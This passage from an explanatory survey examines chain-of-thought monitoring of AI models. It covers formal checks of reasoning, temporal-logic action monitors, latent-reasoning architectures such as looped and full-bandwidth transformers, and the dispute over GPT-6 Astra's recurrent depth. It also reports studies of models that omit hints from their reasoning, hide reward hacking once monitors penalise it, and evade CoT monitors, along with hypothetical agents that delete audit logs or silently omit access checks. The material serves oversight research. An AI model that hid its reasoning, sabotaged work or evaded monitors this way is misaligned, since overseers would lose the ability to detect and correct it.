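The trace counts as valid only if every check passes. The first step hides the chain of thought from the translator model, which might otherwise leave out the forbidden cell to make the robot's plan look consistent. But the second step's instructions tell the translator to add any assumptions that appear only in the chain of thought, so a convenient false assumption can still get in, and only the language-model audit could catch it.

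Zhong and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics, robot planning, and puzzles about family relationships. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model that also did the translating and auditing. Chain-of-Verification is an earlier method in which a model writes questions to check its own draft.

| Task | No verification | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace | Calculations checked by code |
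|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 |
| Robot planning | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 | 62 to 71 |
| Family relationships | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 2.8 |

The planning result is the most convincing. The mathematics test had only 30 problems, so the improvement there was just two more correct answers. On the family puzzles, where code could check almost nothing, VeryTrace did no better than the earlier method. Replacing the mechanical checks with language-model audits lowered the score on medium-sized planning tasks from 91 to 84 percent, so the mechanical checks do help somewhat. A weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, improved from 8.7 to 36.3 percent on planning, but the stronger Qwen model translated and audited its work, which may explain some of the gain.

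The verifier was tested separately on a set of school mathematics solutions, where it accepted 9.7 percent of the faulty ones and rejected 11.4 percent of the correct ones. These error rates are respectable for a classifier, but a proof checker accepts no faulty proofs unless it has a bug. The whole system is only as reliable as the translator and the auditor, which are both language models.

### True equations, wrong answer

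A better translation would only partly fix this, because reasoning can be wrong without containing a false step. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) had an old and weak model, LLaMA-2-7B, attempt 1,319 school mathematics problems and checked its equations with an algebra program. In 67.1 percent of the failures, every equation was true.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are correct, but the first has nothing to do with the problem, and the right answer is $18. Hegde's detector, which combined several checks on the text, flagged only 12 percent of traces with a wrong plan but 18.3 percent of correct ones. A current model would solve Janet's problem, so the 67.1 percent figure is weak evidence about today's systems.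 The difficulty remains for harder problems, because checking the arithmetic doesn't show whether the model chose the right calculation.

Hegde also tested the reasoning with a program that turns the trace into a formula, changes one number in the question, and compares the formula's result with the model's new answer. When the price of eggs was changed from $2 to $5, the formula gave 205 and the model answered 450, which suggests that the model wasn't following its stated method. The test caught 81.4 percent of the failures due to a wrong plan or a misread question, but it also rejected 45.5 percent of correct traces.

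### Rules about the order of events

For AI agents, it may be more useful to check what they do than whether their reasoning is valid. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, is well suited to this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, found it to be the most common formal basis for specifying and checking agents' behavior. One of the survey's examples of a rule is that authentication must precede data access. In temporal logic, one can write it as

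(¬access) W authenticated.

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W is the "weak until" operator. The formula forbids access before authentication, and forbids it entirely if authentication never occurs. An agent satisfies the formula if it searches a public catalog, logs in and then opens a customer's record, but if it opens the record before logging in, it violates the formula at that moment, whatever it does later. Software can translate the formula into a security automaton and use it to block the forbidden step.

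The same formula works for conversations. A bank might require that its assistant not disclose an account balance until the customer has proved their identity:

(¬disclose) W verified.

Logging software can record an agent's database access exactly, but a person or a classifier has to decide whether a sentence discloses an account balance. If a classifier mislabels 1 percent of messages, independently, it will make at least one mistake in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent of 100-message conversations. Not every mistake changes the formal rule's verdict, but the verdict can't be more reliable than the rule's input labels.

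### Complete plans and improvised ones

Checking a complete plan before the agent starts gives the strongest guarantee. If the agent has to follow a fixed workflow, software can examine every path through it and reject an unsafe plan before anything irreversible happens. Fifteen of the 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* use methods that check before execution, but most need a finite workflow specified in advance. An agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one has no complete plan to check.

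Eight studies use runtime checks, which work for improvised plans but can't cover actions the agent hasn't generated yet. In one study of household agents, runtime monitoring cut unsafe actions by about 65 percent. However, a blocked agent can try another unsafe action or fail to finish the task. The survey therefore emphasizes the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety rule. In a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, the monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5 percent in most settings, a shortfall the survey calls the verifier tax.

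No approach in the survey is at once sound, complete, scalable, correct in how it links rules to their real-world meaning, and useful to the person who wants the task done. The supporting numbers are uncertain, since the survey gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest rating for strength of evidence, and the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study.

Writing the rule down correctly is also difficult. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Such errors are easy to miss because the output usually has valid syntax. For example, a model might translate "data access requires authentication" as

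G(access → F authenticated),

where G means "always" and F means "at some point from now on". This formula allows an agent to open the record first and log in an hour later. A monitor would enforce it perfectly, and everyone would believe that the records were protected. A person can catch the error in a formula this short, but a company's full policy may need hundreds of longer ones.

### Valid reasoning with a harmful aim

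Even with a perfect translation, a step checker would detect faulty reasoning rather than misbehavior. Suppose an agent reasons that the audit log records every transfer, that someone will read the log on Friday, and that it must therefore delete the entry before then to keep its transfer secret. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a logic checker would accept it. An honest agent that adds up an invoice wrongly would fail the same check. A repair loop like VeryTrace's could even help a harmful plan succeed, because it finds mistakes and sends them back for correction whether or not the plan is harmless.

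A developer can add "never delete log entries" as a constraint, and the check then works for that action. "Never do anything harmful" is harder to check because it doesn't specify which actions are harmful. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that verification requires a specification. They reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking, which looks like a comparatively well-defined task. They found that automated systems still routinely produce justifications without any stated criterion for when a justification is correct, and that fact-checking organizations rate claims on scales with no agreed conversion between them.

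Deception is even harder to check with formal rules because there is no exact test for intent. A definition based on intent, such as asserting p while believing that p is false and intending the listener to believe p, also misses cases where someone misleads with true statements. Whether an action is harmful depends on the circumstances too. Deleting a customer's data may be sabotage, or it may be what the customer asked for.

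Formal checking can still catch some misbehavior if developers apply it to the product instead of the reasoning. In the earlier example, a coding agent deliberately leaves out one access check while moving a database. A step checker may find all of its written reasoning valid, but the developer could require a formal proof from the agent that every query in the new system passes through an access check. The agent could not produce a valid proof for the sabotaged code, whatever it wrote or left out in its chain of thought. This method works only if someone thought of that requirement beforehand and stated it correctly.

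## What if the reasoning does not pass through text?

A chain-of-thought monitor depends on the fact that, in an ordinary transformer, a result from the top of the network can return to the bottom only as a token. Engineers know several ways to build a second route, and some of them make models better or cheaper to run. A model with such a route can do latent reasoning, which means it reasons at length in its activations (the lists of numbers inside the network) while its text shows little of that reasoning.

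The designs differ widely in how much reasoning they allow outside the monitor's view. One measure of this is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps between two readable points. It is at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Reusing the weights makes the network deeper without adding parameters. If the whole stack runs k times per token, the opaque serial depth is k times that of a single pass. The total depth is not necessarily large, and Redwood Research points out that a block of 60 layers run twice is about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers.

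That calculation assumes that the rounds start afresh with each token, which depends on how the model stores its intermediate results. A transformer keeps them in a cache so that later tokens can use them. Normally, a layer can read only what layers at the same depth or shallower produced for earlier tokens. Some looped designs instead share one cache between rounds, so the first round for a new token can read what the last round produced for the previous one. MBaert (2026) points out in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* that the tokens could be arbitrary filler while the real reasoning moves through the cache. The depth then grows with every token, even if the number of rounds per token never changes.

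### Passing a state sideways

Recurrent layers pass a hidden state from each token to the next at the same level of the network. A chain of computation can therefore move up a layer or right by a token, but never down. With L layers and T tokens, it can make at most L + T moves. If each move to the right takes 12 steps, then 10,000 tokens add 120,000 steps, about ten times the depth of a pass through Gemma 3 27B.

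Many modern recurrent layers are much shallower than this. Mamba, a well-known design, updates its state by a rule of the form h ← a·h + b, where a and b do not depend on h. Two such updates combine into one of the same form:

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

A circuit can merge the updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about log T rounds instead of T. Opaque serial depth is based on the shallowest known circuit, even though the software usually processes the tokens one by one. Redwood Research rates the increase from Mamba, and from the related DeltaNet layers in the open model Kimi-K3, as only moderate.

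### Thoughts as vectors

Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, reasons without generating tokens. An ordinary model converts its final hidden state into a token and discards the state. Coconut instead feeds the state back into the first layer as the next "thought" and produces text only for the answer.

Suppose a model has a depth of 11,700 per pass, roughly that of Gemma 3 27B, and needs 10,000 steps of reasoning. If it writes each step as a readable token, the longest unread chain is 11,700. If the steps are latent, the bound is 11,700 × 10,000 = 117 million. The model makes the same number of passes in both cases, but writing out the steps gives a monitor 10,000 tokens to read.

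Discrete tokens can also be unreadable. In a method called abstract chain of thought, developers add new tokens to the vocabulary, and the model learns their meanings during training. Other methods feed a weighted mixture of several words back into the model. Redwood Research counts all of these steps as unreadable.

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that existing latent reasoning methods do worse than written reasoning in models with more than a billion parameters, and that the gap widens with scale. They propose looping as a way to close it. If they or others succeed, developers will have to give up some performance to keep reasoning in text.

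### Keeping the text and adding a wider channel

A newer design keeps the tokens and sends the hidden state along with them. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, start from the observation that a token is a very narrow channel. Their model has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits. The hidden state that an ordinary model discards is a list of 1,536 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. Their model computes its next input from both:

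input = (W_H · h) ⊙ σ(W_G · e).

Here h is the previous hidden state from the top layer, e is the list of numbers that represents the token just chosen, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. So the token determines how much of each entry of the transformed hidden state is kept. This adds less than 1 percent to the computation per token.

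Training is harder. An ordinary transformer trains quickly because it can process every position of an existing text at once. With feedback, position 500 has to wait for the final state at position 499. Wang and colleagues avoid the wait with an approximation:

1. Run the whole text through the network as usual and keep the top state at each position.
2. Shift these states one position to the right, combine them with the tokens, and run the whole text again.
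3. For some batches, repeat step 2 with the new states.

Training rewards good predictions in every pass and sends corrections back through the hidden states, which directly shapes what those states carry. The first three quarters of training are ordinary. When the last quarter used only two passes, the model became unstable as soon as the feedback ran longer than in training. Giving 3 percent of all batches a third pass fixed this, and the model then stayed stable through 30 rounds.

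The table shows the percentage of problems solved by instruction-tuned models with a billion parameters. The models had one attempt at each mathematics problem and three at each coding problem. The full-bandwidth model was trained on 400 billion tokens of text, and for the results in the first column it also processed each prompt twice.

| Test | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Same model, feedback off | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
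|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.1 | 68.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 48.8 | 45.4 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 48.8 | 45.7 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 42.3 | 40.2 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

The second column gives the most informative comparison, because the weights are identical and only the feedback differs. The comparison with the ordinary 400-billion-token model slightly favors the new design, whose extra passes meant that pretraining used about as much compute as 600 billion tokens of ordinary training. Still, the new design beat the trillion-token model on three of the four tests. This experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would hold in a model hundreds of times larger.

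Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter reasoning with the feedback on, as one would expect if intermediate results had moved into the hidden state. The effect was weaker after training on examples of ordinary written reasoning. Wang and colleagues warn that their method makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder. The model still writes text at every step, but a chain of hidden states now runs alongside it from the first generated token to the last. Redwood Research therefore multiplies the depth of a forward pass by the number of tokens, as it does for Coconut.

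### Memories without words

An agent that keeps notes in ordinary language does not increase its opaque serial depth, because each note can be read. If it stores activations instead, it can retrieve a vector, process it further and store the result for next time. Doing this once in each of 1,000 sessions, with a depth of 11,700 per pass, can build up a chain of 11.7 million steps over weeks or months. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the depth cannot be bounded in terms of the network's size and the length of its text. One could count every use of the memory instead, but they expect the resulting number to be too high to reassure anyone.

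The same problem arises if agents send each other activations instead of messages. Measuring only depth understates the danger, because thousands of agents could cooperate in private even if their longest chain of computation were no longer than a single agent's. Redwood Research therefore suggests also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

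### Text diffusion: many drafts, little depth

A text diffusion model works on a whole passage at once, starting from a blank or scrambled draft and revising all of it over a series of rounds. If each round passes on only a draft in ordinary tokens, a monitor can read every draft. The depth of hidden reasoning between drafts is then limited to that of one pass, however many rounds there are.

The drafts may be hard to follow even when the bound is low. A chain of thought usually presents one idea after another, whereas a diffusion model may change words throughout a draft at the same time. Redwood Research expects such drafts to be substantially less legible than a chain of thought, especially after heavy reinforcement learning. Some diffusion models also pass hidden states from round to round. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma has a high opaque serial depth for this reason.

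The following bounds come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, except those for looped and full-bandwidth transformers, which follow Redwood Research's rules. The bounds omit constant factors. D is the number of values per token in each layer, and S is the number of latent steps.

| Design | What escapes the text | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One pass | L(log T + log D) |
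| Looped transformer, separate caches | k rounds per token | k · L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers | A state passed sideways | (L + T) log D |
| Coconut | All reasoning before the answer | S · L(log T + log D) |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | A hidden state beside each token | T · L(log T + log D) |
| Persistent memory of activations | A state carried between sessions | None in terms of L, T and D |
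| Text diffusion with readable drafts | One pass | L(log T + log D) |

### The same computing power without the evidence

Moving the reasoning out of the text doesn't necessarily make a model less powerful. To simulate a Turing machine, an open-ended decoder needs a loop and a searchable record of its earlier steps, but the record doesn't have to be human-readable. Vectors can hold it as well as tokens can. Wang and colleagues note that passing T tokens through L layers allows a number of sequential steps proportional to T × L, with or without their design's feedback. An ordinary model can already compute for that long, but it has to put part of its working into tokens.

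The limits on proof also still apply, because a latent loop that may run forever can encode the halting problem. Developers would need runtime checks as much as before, but a CoT monitor would have nothing useful to read. Monitors that check only actions, such as the two-state automaton that blocks delete commands, would be unaffected.

### A standard that applies before training

All these bounds depend on which points count as readable, a question that Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave largely to judgment. Redwood Research has proposed a specific standard, first on its blog in September 2026 and then in a paper that November. A point in the computation counts as an interpretable bottleneck if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires three things:

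- **Origin.** Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at this point. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
- **No new outputs.** Practically every possible output got its meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a defined purpose, such as the one that ends a text. This excludes Coconut's vectors and the invented tokens of abstract chain of thought.
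- **No change of use.** Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another type of data, for example as a code for its activations.

Redwood Research also notes that, under these rules, training must not send gradients back through the tokens. Gradients show how to adjust each number slightly to make later layers more accurate. In an ordinary model, the choice of a token interrupts them. Without that interruption, training could gradually turn the outputs into whatever private code is most useful to the later layers.

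The depth between rooted points is easy to estimate. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, Redwood Research gives the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Its circuits allow more powerful gates than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the numbers are smaller. Gemma 3 1B has a bound of 1,954 on this definition and 4,490 on the other, and only figures on the same definition are comparable. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. At current rates of growth, the depth of ordinary transformers would double only every three to four years.

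An auditor can apply the standard before training begins, using the architecture, the training plan and the developer's intended settings. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns what programs do rather than how they are built. The bound holds for every prompt, so if it is 12,000, no input can make the model carry out a longer chain of steps between two rooted tokens. An auditor can therefore verify one precondition of CoT monitoring statically, even though the model's behavior cannot be verified that way.

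The check covers only this precondition. If reinforcement learning later turns the chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as rooted and the depth stays the same. Redwood Research accepts this limitation so that the result doesn't depend on how training turns out. It also worries that a legibility requirement would encourage developers to train models to produce clean-looking text, which could make the text less faithful to the models' reasoning.

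The measure can also raise false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalization procedures, which together account for 12,200 steps. Each procedure rescales just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't contain a hidden plan. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in the definition and suggests treating such cases as exceptions. Outsiders can apply the standard only if the developer discloses the model's design, which is a more serious problem.

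### The dispute over Astra

This difficulty became a public controversy in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. According to 董's Chinese account of that report, *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, OpenAI was limiting the number of loops to keep the chain of thought visible.

Many safety researchers were alarmed. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) quotes former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, who wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Several other experts worried less about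 Astra itself than about competitors copying the method and taking it much further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" that began with confused reporting. Constantin notes that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are.

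If his statement is accurate, Astra is far from a model like Coconut, because doubling a depth of 10,000 gives 20,000, not 100 million. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the original report "very bad if true", welcomed the clarification as great news. But GPT-4 is from 2023 and may not be the best comparison. Redwood Research considers it plausible that the models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. An increase of that size would normally take years.

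In his short statement, Pachocki also did not say whether his figure includes paths through a shared cache, the loophole that MBaert described. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) concludes that OpenAI has probably kept the number of loops below the practical maximum, but that the design is still a step toward more opaque reasoning.

In defense of looping, Raschka argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also need fewer written steps. This is right for two models of equal depth, but depth is easier to add to a looped model. Making an ordinary transformer deeper makes all of its training slower and more expensive. A looped model can do most of its training with few loops and then run with more, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, as *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent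 architecture?* points out. An audit of a looped model therefore has to establish how many loops the deployed version may use, and someone has to check that this number doesn't change.

It is also unclear how much the architecture contributed to Astra's behavior. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt's observation that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", and OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its CoT monitors when told to. In his essay, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, attributes the weakening of CoT monitoring to three other causes:

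- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and communication, some of which developers have to supervise.
- They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

Mowshowitz doubts that growing capability alone explains such a large drop, and Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. OpenAI could learn more by running the same model with different numbers of loops and comparing how well monitors do, but outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the model's weights or design. Dean Ball, who rejected the claim that OpenAI had switched to latent reasoning, compared the episode to people arguing about companies' finances on social media instead of reading audited accounts.

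### Can anyone read the hidden states?

If reasoning moves into activations, a monitor might still be able to translate them into text. The simplest method is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state to show which words the state most resembles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether this could make Coconut's latent reasoning readable, but assume for their bound that it doesn't.

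Natural language autoencoders, which researchers introduced in May 2026, produce whole passages instead of single words. One network describes an activation in text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so it rewards text from which a network can recover the activation, whether or not a person would understand the text correctly. A long description could look like sensible prose while its choice of words works as a code for the activation.

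Redwood Research describes an extreme case of this, an imaginary model that converts its hidden state into text after every step, converts the text back, and continues. All its reasoning passes through English, but if the reconstruction is nearly perfect, the model computes the same thing as one that reasons in vectors, and the English may mean nothing. The rule against changing the use of tokens exists mainly to exclude this case. Rewording the text between steps would destroy a code based on particular words, but a network could also learn to hide information in the meaning of sentences, which rewording would preserve.

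In a 2026 study of DiffusionGemma, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that they could often work out what the model's hidden states encoded. Redwood Research welcomes such work but doubts that it can fully replace readable reasoning, and expects it to become less effective as models grow. A network that has learned to reason in vectors may follow several lines of thought at once and use concepts people have no words for.

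Activation probes are a less ambitious approach. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to detect one property in the hidden states, such as signs of deception. Wang and colleagues suggest using probes to monitor full-bandwidth models. In a small test on artificial sequences, they trained probes to recover facts set at the beginning of a sequence from the network's state at the end. With feedback, the probes did much better in the early layers, which shows that a classifier could extract the information from them. But the researchers knew what to look for and had the correct answers to train on. Nobody has such labels for a plan that no one has thought of, though a person reading a chain of thought can come across such a plan by accident. Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, said that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined it.

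Pachocki hopes to combine the two approaches by training much larger monitors with direct access to a model's internals. Such monitors need the model's hidden states, which an ordinary transcript doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues found that running a saved text through the model again approximately recovers these states. On four mathematics solutions averaging 420 tokens, three passes reproduced the cache to within about 1.2 percent and gave the same most likely next token 99.88 percent of the time. They developed the method to resume interrupted conversations, but an investigator could use it to reconstruct a suspicious run if the developer grants access to the weights.

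## Does the written reasoning reflect what the model does?

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the factors that caused the model's answer or action. A chain of thought written in plain English is still unfaithful if it omits an important factor or gives a reason that made no difference.

Faithfulness is a hyperproperty (a property of a set of runs), so a single run cannot establish it. If a model writes that it chose option C because of a theorem, part of the claim is that it might have answered differently without the theorem. Researchers test such claims by changing something and running the model again.

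### Planting a hint

Most tests of written reasoning change the model's input. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A, followed by a new question. The models often switched to A on the new question and justified it with arguments about the subject matter, almost never mentioning the pattern.

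Later tests usually plant a hint in the question itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the procedure formally:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and ask again, this time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the question only if the model switches to the hinted option.
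4. Check whether the chain of thought from the second run mentions the hint.

The simplest faithfulness score is then

F = (switches where the chain of thought mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option).

Suppose a model given hints switches its answer on 80 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in 20 of those runs. Its score is 25 percent. The other 120 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them. Some of the 80 switches may be due to chance, so careful versions of the test correct for this, as do the intervention evaluations of monitors.

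In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic kept the question the same but cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then let the model answer. If inserting a wrong intermediate result doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't rely on that result. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the research since then, reports that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning, so a single score can't describe how faithful a model is.

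A chain of thought can do well on Lanham's test and badly on the hint test, because the model may use every step it writes while a hint it never mentions determines what those steps are.

### Hints that models used and did not mention

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the hint test to two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. For a more troubling class of hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, along with the answer, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. The unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

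The same researchers then trained models in a form of reward hacking, giving them questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarding them for choosing those answers. The models learned to do so on more than 99 percent of the prompts, but in more than half of the test environments they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. Often they justified the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the model answers a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

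This seems to conflict with the reward hacking at OpenAI, where models wrote "Let's hack" and a monitor caught them. The tasks may explain the difference, since cheating on a programming task usually takes some planning and copying a letter from a hint takes none. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that multiple-choice quizzes with planted hints are unlike real work.

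The percentages are also uncertain, partly because they depend on which model judges whether a chain of thought mentions the hint and relies on it. Claude 3 Opus gives the same transcripts much lower faithfulness scores than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 does. In later reruns, R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and its chains of thought looked far more faithful.

Newer Claude models still follow planted hints, but less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, especially when the hint is wrong. This is an improvement, but it leaves fewer cases to score. Models also tend to mention wrong hints more often than correct ones. For many of the newest models, outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have been in the original.

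### An incomplete account can still be evidence

An explanation can leave out a hint without being false. Suppose a hint makes a model look more closely at option C, and the model then finds a good argument for C, writes it down and relies on it. The written argument did lead to the answer, although the model never mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues on such grounds that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

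In *State over Tokens* (2025), Mosh Levy and colleagues describe reasoning tokens as the stored state of a computation, like the contents of a program's memory, and not as an explanation of it. Memory doesn't have to contain the reasons for the program's steps, and someone who reads the tokens as ordinary prose may misunderstand what they do for the model.

This view fits the argument from necessity, which implies that when a task is hard, the text must carry information, but not that a reader can understand it.

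In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR argued that such text is useful. Its researchers replaced the easy hints with ones that took work to decipher. When a model had to write out that work to use a hint, the work almost always appeared in its chain of thought. Scott Emmons and colleagues found a similar result, which Arav Dhoot replicated across eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, including wrong ones, but when a hint required real computation, they wrote it down.

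A chain of thought can be monitorable even when it is unfaithful. Suppose an agent writes that it will delete the audit log to free up disk space, but it is really trying to conceal a transfer. The stated reason is false, but the monitor can still stop the deletion because the agent wrote down what it planned to do.

Conversely, *Lie to Me* cites work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors. The coding agent that silently omits an access check is an example. A test that edits its written steps would show that it relies on them, but none of those steps reveals the sabotage.

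*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, presented at ICML in 2026, calls for developers to report the quality of the reasoning text separately from the performance of the monitor that reads it. It proposes two indicators for the text, naturalness and faithfulness, and two for the monitor, how much it detects and how much access to the text helps it. None of the three developers audited (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) disclosed all four.

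Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that monitoring chains of thought will miss some misbehavior but is promising enough to use alongside other methods. METR's result supports this for misbehavior that takes a lot of thought. For misbehavior that takes almost none, such as copying a leaked answer, Anthropic's low rates are still more relevant.

### What ordinary training does to the text

Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The reward depends only on the answer, so the chain of thought can change in any way that doesn't make the answer worse.

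*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies one result of this freedom, the strange and seemingly nonsensical language in some models' reasoning. Koller proves that this kind of training does not limit how far the language can drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, does. In his experiments, drift appeared when models learned reasoning tasks that nobody could get the base model to do. He also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. A developer who insists on ordinary English may therefore have to accept a weaker model, although the theorem alone doesn't determine how much weaker.

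Despite drift, reinforcement learning doesn't always make monitoring harder. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of problems. They then measured a monitor's performance with g-mean², the score from OpenAI's evaluations. The table gives the average gain for the two models on science, coding and general-knowledge tests. The last column gives the gain from the best score in the first 300 steps.

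| Training problems | Best gain by step 300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds mixed | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Coding | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and on mathematics some of it was later lost. Anthropic saw the same pattern when it trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard math and coding problems. Faithfulness first rose by 63 percent on one test and 41 percent on another, relative to its starting level. It then leveled off at 28 percent on the first test and 20 percent on the second, even as training continued.

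Monitorability depends a good deal on the choice of training problems. Xiong and colleagues found that adding a stage of instruction-following problems after other training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's best monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64. Greater ability didn't reliably bring greater monitorability, and in several domains one rose as the other fell. The gains in monitorability don't seem to come from a stronger dependence on the written reasoning, but they did accompany more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. A model that attends more closely to its prompt may mention a hint more often, which raises its score on tests with hints but may do little to help a monitor detect a plan the model came up with itself.

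Developers sometimes also reward short reasoning, because every token costs money. This tends to preserve what the model needs to reach the right answer, but it may remove sentences that only help a monitor, since they add length without improving the answer.

### Rewarding a clean-looking trace

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training when a monitor caught it planning to cheat in its chain of thought. With enough training pressure, the model still cheated, but its chain of thought no longer revealed the intention. The penalty applied to the text, while the reward for passing the task still favored cheating, so the model could avoid the penalty and still earn the reward by changing only what it wrote.

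Google DeepMind reports a similar effect in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The company analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward depended directly on the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks that the text did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26 percent in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent. Someone reading only the text would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the chain of thought, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

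Training pressure on the chain of thought does the most harm when it conflicts with the reward for the outcome. The two can also favor the same behavior, for example when the model is rewarded for writing down intermediate results that it needs anyway. Small amounts of pressure may also do little damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear drop in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and its policy is still to avoid such grading.

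### Can models control what they write?

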